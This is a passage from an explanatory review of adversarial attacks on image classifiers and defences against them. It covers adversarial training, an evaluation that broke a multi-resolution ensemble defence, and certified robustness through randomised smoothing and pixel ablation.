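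Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternative labels harder to rule out. For a pattern with a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Over ten images, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, when guessing would give 25%. People seem to have used colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels, which falls well short of recognising the object. Guessing which label a network gave a pattern is also different from mistaking the pattern for that object.

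Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of pictures made from the same photograph and could look for as long as they liked. The researchers had subtly altered one picture to make networks see a cat, for example, and the other to make them see a truck. Participants had to choose which picture looked more like a cat, although the original photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck.

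Participants chose the picture that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. Both pictures contained an adversarial change, so people could not get this result just by avoiding the more damaged one. The effect grew with the size of the change but was present even when no pixel value had moved by more than 2 levels out of 255. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) explain in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

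An earlier experiment in the same study showed pictures in brief flashes, with changes of up to 32 levels. People confused the original category with the one the alteration favoured 4 to 9 percentage points more often than when the researchers had turned the alteration upside down. This evidence is weaker, because changes that large may have covered important parts of the object.

These effects on people are real but much smaller than those on networks. The alterations change a network's answer completely, while people still see the original object and show only a slight preference when forced to compare images. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks respond to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images, and they found that networks relying more on shape were closer to people in this respect. The researchers designed the changes to fool networks, since nobody can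 calculate the most damaging change for a particular person's visual system. People may therefore have larger weaknesses that these experiments could not reveal.

### Training against attacks

The most established defence is adversarial training, which replaces random noise in training with changes chosen to cause errors. It aims to minimise the average over training images of

max L(f(x + δ), y), with no value of δ larger than ε

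where δ is now a chosen change and the other symbols mean the same as in noise training. For each batch of images, the training program first looks for a damaging δ by repeatedly adjusting every value in the direction that increases the loss, cutting off changes that exceed ε. It then trains the network on the altered images. Unlike the noise generator of Rusak and colleagues, this search tailors the change to each photograph.

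Adversarial training also improves tolerance of random corruption. In a comparison by Ford and colleagues, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy in impulse noise from 53% to 69%, although training on Gaussian noise raised it to 82%. Noise training also gave some protection against attacks, but less than adversarial training did. Both kinds of training made the network less accurate in fog and at low contrast. At the strongest contrast reduction, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 86% to 55%.

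Attacks can make even strong adversarially trained networks misclassify many images. The best of the four networks that Reznik and colleagues examined correctly named 79.7% of clean ImageNet pictures but 62.3% of attacked ones, although the attack could change each pixel value by only 4 levels.

### A defence inspired by the eye

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that did not need adversarial training. People see an object through constant small eye movements and at different levels of blur. To imitate this, the defence makes copies of a picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour, and gives the network all four copies at once.

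The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car may leave earlier layers still scoring dog higher. A rule called CrossMax puts the layers' scores on a common scale and then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each category instead of the average, so that one layer's large error can't determine the answer.

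Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, against changes of up to 8 levels out of 255. When they searched for changes that would make the network classify an image as a particular object, the results often looked like that object to people. This suggested that the network had learned features similar to those people use.

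The defence's reported robustness was mostly due to weak attacks. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it in several ways in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how slightly changing each pixel value would affect the loss. The defence's random noise and CrossMax made the gradient unreliable, so attacks missed errors that were still there. The researchers calculated the gradient on a version without CrossMax, averaged it over many random draws, and used the resulting images against the full defence.

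| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Long gradient search | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, calculated without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are corrected results. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a bug in the first version of the evaluation had allowed changes of up to 160 levels, 20 times the limit. Fort argued that the defence keeps some robustness when attacks stay within the limit.

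The corrected figures support this for CIFAR-100 but hardly for CIFAR-10. A program that gave the same answer to every picture would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, and no attack could lower those scores. With 100 test pictures from each set, the 11.3% on CIFAR-10 is indistinguishable from 10%, while the 13.8% on CIFAR-100 is clearly above 1%. The defence's human-looking attack images were therefore poor evidence of strong robustness.

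### Robust networks and human judgement

Several studies have found that adversarial training makes networks more like people in some ways. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work with small pictures, in which people tended to agree with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. In their own study, they examined cases where adversarially trained networks disagree with each other.

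Researchers used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and searched its inputs for pictures that two classifiers would confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. The search could make changes far larger than those used in adversarial training. It produced 1,008 pictures covering every pairing of four robust classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' categories, with ten judging each picture.

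| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack | Agreement with people on pictures designed to divide it from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

The majority choice of the other nine people predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so people mostly agreed about what the pictures showed. Even on pictures that all ten people put in the same category, the networks stayed close to 50%.

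The design of the experiment partly explains these scores. The two networks in each comparison always gave opposite answers and people had only those two options, so each human answer matched exactly one network. The average over the four networks therefore had to be 50%. An individual network could still have scored much higher if people had usually agreed with it, but none of the four was closer to human judgement than the others.

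Reznik and colleagues got a fairer estimate of the gap by testing 17 other robust networks, which the search had not targeted, on the same pictures. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% between two people. The search had selected the pictures for dividing robust networks, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary photographs.

Among the 17 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping the same answer on images within a small distance of each training photograph. It does not directly teach the network where to separate categories in the much larger space between photographs, where these pictures lay.

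## Proven guarantees obtained by adding noise or deleting pixels

A network that passes tests with known attacks can still fail under a stronger one, as the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence did. A mathematical proof can rule out failure for every change up to a given size, and one can be derived from a network's tolerance of random corruption. The method classifies many randomly corrupted copies of an image and takes the majority answer. A small, deliberately chosen change to the image has little effect on the vote because the random corruption is much larger.

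### Randomised smoothing

When the corruption is additive noise, the method is called randomised smoothing. Other researchers had proposed it with weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible without knowing more about the network. Their procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies, add fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to each, and classify them. The most common answer becomes the candidate.
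2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get the candidate answer.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound, p, on the share the candidate would get over infinitely many copies. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and a radius, R. Otherwise, give no answer.

The radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ gives a number of standard deviations, as in Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to a network's nearest error. No change shorter than R can alter the majority answer.

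Suppose σ is 0.5, half the brightness range, and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same answer. Then p is about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, and R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The noise in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels typically has a length of 194, about 167 times the largest change the guarantee covers.

Unlike Ford and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues did not have to assume a flat boundary, because their guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies rather than to the network's answer on the original image. The network may make an error very close to that image, but a small pocket of errors barely affects the vote because noisy copies rarely land in it.

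### Why the guarantee holds

The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of points around it. If an adversary moves the image a distance δ, the cloud moves with it. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most noisy copies are almost equally likely to come from either. The candidate's share can fall a lot only if the network gives that answer mainly where the old cloud is denser than the new one.

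Cohen and colleagues worked out which network would lose the most votes. Among all networks that give the candidate answer to a share p of the original copies, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the adversary's move. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the image, and the move brings the image δ/σ closer. The candidate's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example above, a move of 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a move of 1.0 lowers it to 63%. It reaches 50% at 1.16. Any other network with the same original share keeps at least as many votes.

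The proof works for networks of any design or size, but the guarantee is useful only if the network can recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the share of test images that a method names correctly with a guarantee covering any changes to the image's values that add up to 0.5 or less. Smoothing with uniform noise gave a certified accuracy of 10.2% without noise in training and 69.8% with it. Guessing would score 10%.

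On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. A radius of 0.5 is larger than the change that made a classifier label Ford and colleagues' panda as a poodle.

### Cleaning the noisy copies

Researchers can put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier instead of training a new one on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this arrangement, with denoisers trained for the purpose. The guarantee still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as a single network in the proof.

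In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser and a ready-made image classifier, without training either further. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 33% for the original denoised smoothing. Their classifier was trained on more images, which may account for some of the gain.

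Carlini and colleagues took the diffusion model's estimate of the clean picture after a single step, instead of running the usual many steps, which add fresh noise each time. The result was blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while the full process added sharp details that could turn the object into something else. A many-step method that adds no fresh noise can do better than a single step. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, one classifier was right on 53.8% of pictures cleaned by such a method and 35.8% of those cleaned in one step.

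At a radius of 3.0, the system's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 13.1%, below the 23.4% of the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model generates content that was not in the original image when the noise is very heavy.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
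|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noise (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Ready-made diffusion model and classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| One network that handles noise and names the object (January 2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion model, with a classifier trained on its worst errors (September 2025) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Noise level chosen for each image (December 2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

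The September 2025 results have the highest accuracies in the table. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that the diffusion model would estimate poorly, then trained the classifier on the resulting flawed pictures. They reached 64% accuracy at a radius of 1.0 and 29% at a radius of 3.0. But they tested only 100 pictures, so the 64% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points.

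DensePure, an older method from 2022, may do slightly better at some radii. It cleans each noisy copy several times and takes a vote on the results. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists DensePure's certified accuracy as 67.0% at a radius of 1.0 and 42.2% at 2.0. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) ran DensePure with a limited computing budget and got only 38.4% and 18.4% at the same radii. Rankings therefore depend heavily on the classifier and the amount of computing. The best reported figures are about 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64 to 67% at 1.0 and 40 to 42% at 2.0.

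Lei and colleagues obtained the January 2025 results with their own method, which needs no separate denoiser. They trained a single network to represent clean and noisy versions of a picture similarly, and tested it on 500 pictures.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, addressed the problem that light noise works best for small radii and heavy noise for large ones. Their system uses a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image. The guarantee holds only within the radius where both the chosen noise level and the final answer stay the same. The system is a compromise, since a fixed noise level (σ) of 0.5 did better in their tests at radii up to 1.5 but could guarantee nothing at 2.0.

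### Deleting pixels

Randomised ablation gives a guarantee against an adversary who can change a few pixels by any amount. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) made 10,000 copies of an image, kept a small random set of pixels in each, marked the rest as missing, and took the network's majority answer.

An adversary can affect the network's answer only on copies that contain at least one changed pixel, because any other copy is identical to a copy of the original image.

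MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels. Suppose that each copy keeps 45 of them and an adversary has changed eight. The first changed pixel is missing from a copy with probability 739/784. If it is missing, the second is also missing with probability 738/783, and so on. Multiplying the eight fractions gives 0.62, so the chance that at least one changed pixel appears is 0.38. In general, for d pixels, k kept and ρ changed, this chance is

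Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An answer's share of the vote can fall by at most Δ. An answer with more than 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88 of the vote therefore keeps its majority after any change to eight pixels.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Pixels kept in each copy | 45 | 75 | 1,000 |
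| Accuracy of an ordinary network | 99.1% | 93.0% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 96.7% | 78.3% | 61.0% |
| Changed pixels covered for the median image | 8 | 7 | 16 |

Levine and Feizi tested 400 ImageNet pictures. Pictures that the vote got wrong count as failures in the median, so at least half of the 400 were named correctly and would keep that answer after any change to 16 pixels.

Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to recognise but more likely to contain a changed pixel. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels per copy raised accuracy to 98.8% but lowered the median guarantee to four changed pixels. With five pixels per copy, accuracy fell to 32%.

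The vote may be more robust than guaranteed. An attack on the MNIST system had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, compared with nine for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. A stronger attack might need fewer, but it would still have to change more than eight pixels in an image with the median guarantee.

Levine and Feizi also compared their method with one by Lee and colleagues, which replaces pixels without marking for the network which ones are false. That method's median guarantee was four pixels on MNIST and one colour value of one pixel on ImageNet. When about 10% of the values in an ImageNet-sized picture are kept, deletion leaves 116,168 bits of information about the original and replacement leaves about 50,590. These bit counts assume that every possible image is equally likely, which is not true of photographs.

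*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) described randomised ablation, whose guarantee Jia and colleagues had tightened, as still the leading proven defence of its kind. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) reported better results over a wide range of attack sizes on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, using a method that exploits how images cluster in the data.

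### Costs and limits

The guarantees take a lot of computing. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to classify 100,000 copies of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Lei and colleagues measured times per picture from 6 seconds for their own network to 52 minutes for DensePure. An answer without a radius takes much less computing. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds and 100 copies per picture, although the vote was too close to decide for 12% of pictures.

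*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and is almost ten times as fast. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation, but their guarantee holds only on average over many images, not for each one.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, p is only 0.99993, which caps R at 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore require heavier noise, which makes the system less accurate on unaltered pictures. The classifier used by Carlini and colleagues was 88.6% accurate by itself, but the smoothed system was 82.8% accurate with σ = 0.25 and 60.0% accurate with σ = 1.

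Even the largest of these radii cover only small changes. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. Brightening all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by one level, which nobody would notice, has a length of 1.52. The 4-level attacks that Reznik and colleagues used can reach a length of 6.1, which is larger than every radius in the table.

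Each guarantee also applies to only one measure of change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise protects against changes of limited length, while other kinds of noise suit other measures. Turning one pixel from black to white raises its three colour values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.73. A Gaussian-noise guarantee with a radius of 1.5 doesn't cover that change, but randomised ablation could cover it in 16 pixels at once. Randomised ablation gives no protection if an adversary brightens every pixel by one level, because every copy then contains changed pixels.

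A certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the lower bound p comes from a random sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and develops networks whose guarantees involve no sampling. An adversary could also stay within the radius and make a smoothed system withhold its answer by bringing the vote close to a tie.

An answer guaranteed not to change can still be wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer to every picture has an unlimited certified radius, so *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends reporting certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. The average certified radius over a test set is even easier to inflate. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that training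 methods had raised this average while making networks less robust on hard images.

### Recognition from very few pixels

In randomised ablation, the network classifies each of the 10,000 copies of a picture separately, and Levine and Feizi report its accuracy on single copies of CIFAR-10 pictures. This single-copy accuracy is a more direct measure of how well the network recognises an image from a few pixels than the method's overall accuracy, because the 10,000 copies together reveal the whole picture.

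| Pixels kept, out of 1,024 | Share kept | Accuracy on a single copy |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4% | 57.7% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 68.3% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 77.9% |
| 150 | 14.6% | 83.2% |

The network was not trained on these pictures, so it could not have memorised them. It did partly memorise its training pictures, although it was never shown a complete one, and it scored 96.6% on them with 50 pixels.

For ImageNet, the size of a guarantee shows how often single copies were recognisable. With 1,000 of 50,176 pixels kept, a guarantee against 33 changed pixels requires the correct answer on more than 98.5% of copies. Half of the pictures classified correctly by the vote met this requirement, which is about 30% of all the pictures tested. For these pictures, almost any random 2% of the pixels was enough to pick the right category out of 1,000.

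The same reasoning applies to noise. At σ = 1, a guaranteed radius of 2.0 requires a system to answer correctly on at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues' system achieved this for 29.5% of ImageNet pictures, even though the noise's standard deviation equalled the full brightness range.

The ablation network had two advantages over a viewer looking at a picture with replaced pixels: it had been trained on this kind of damage, and its input marked which pixels were missing. When Levine and Feizi replaced the special code for missing pixels with an average grey, MNIST accuracy fell only from 96.7% to 96.3%, probably because the grey pixels still stood out from the black and white ones.

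When a copy of an image keeps a random 2% of its pixels, only about 15% of those pixels touch another kept pixel. Small parts such as eyes and ears are therefore almost never intact, and the network has to combine scattered samples from across the picture. This is evidence that the network pools information from separate pixels, but not that it interprets them jointly.
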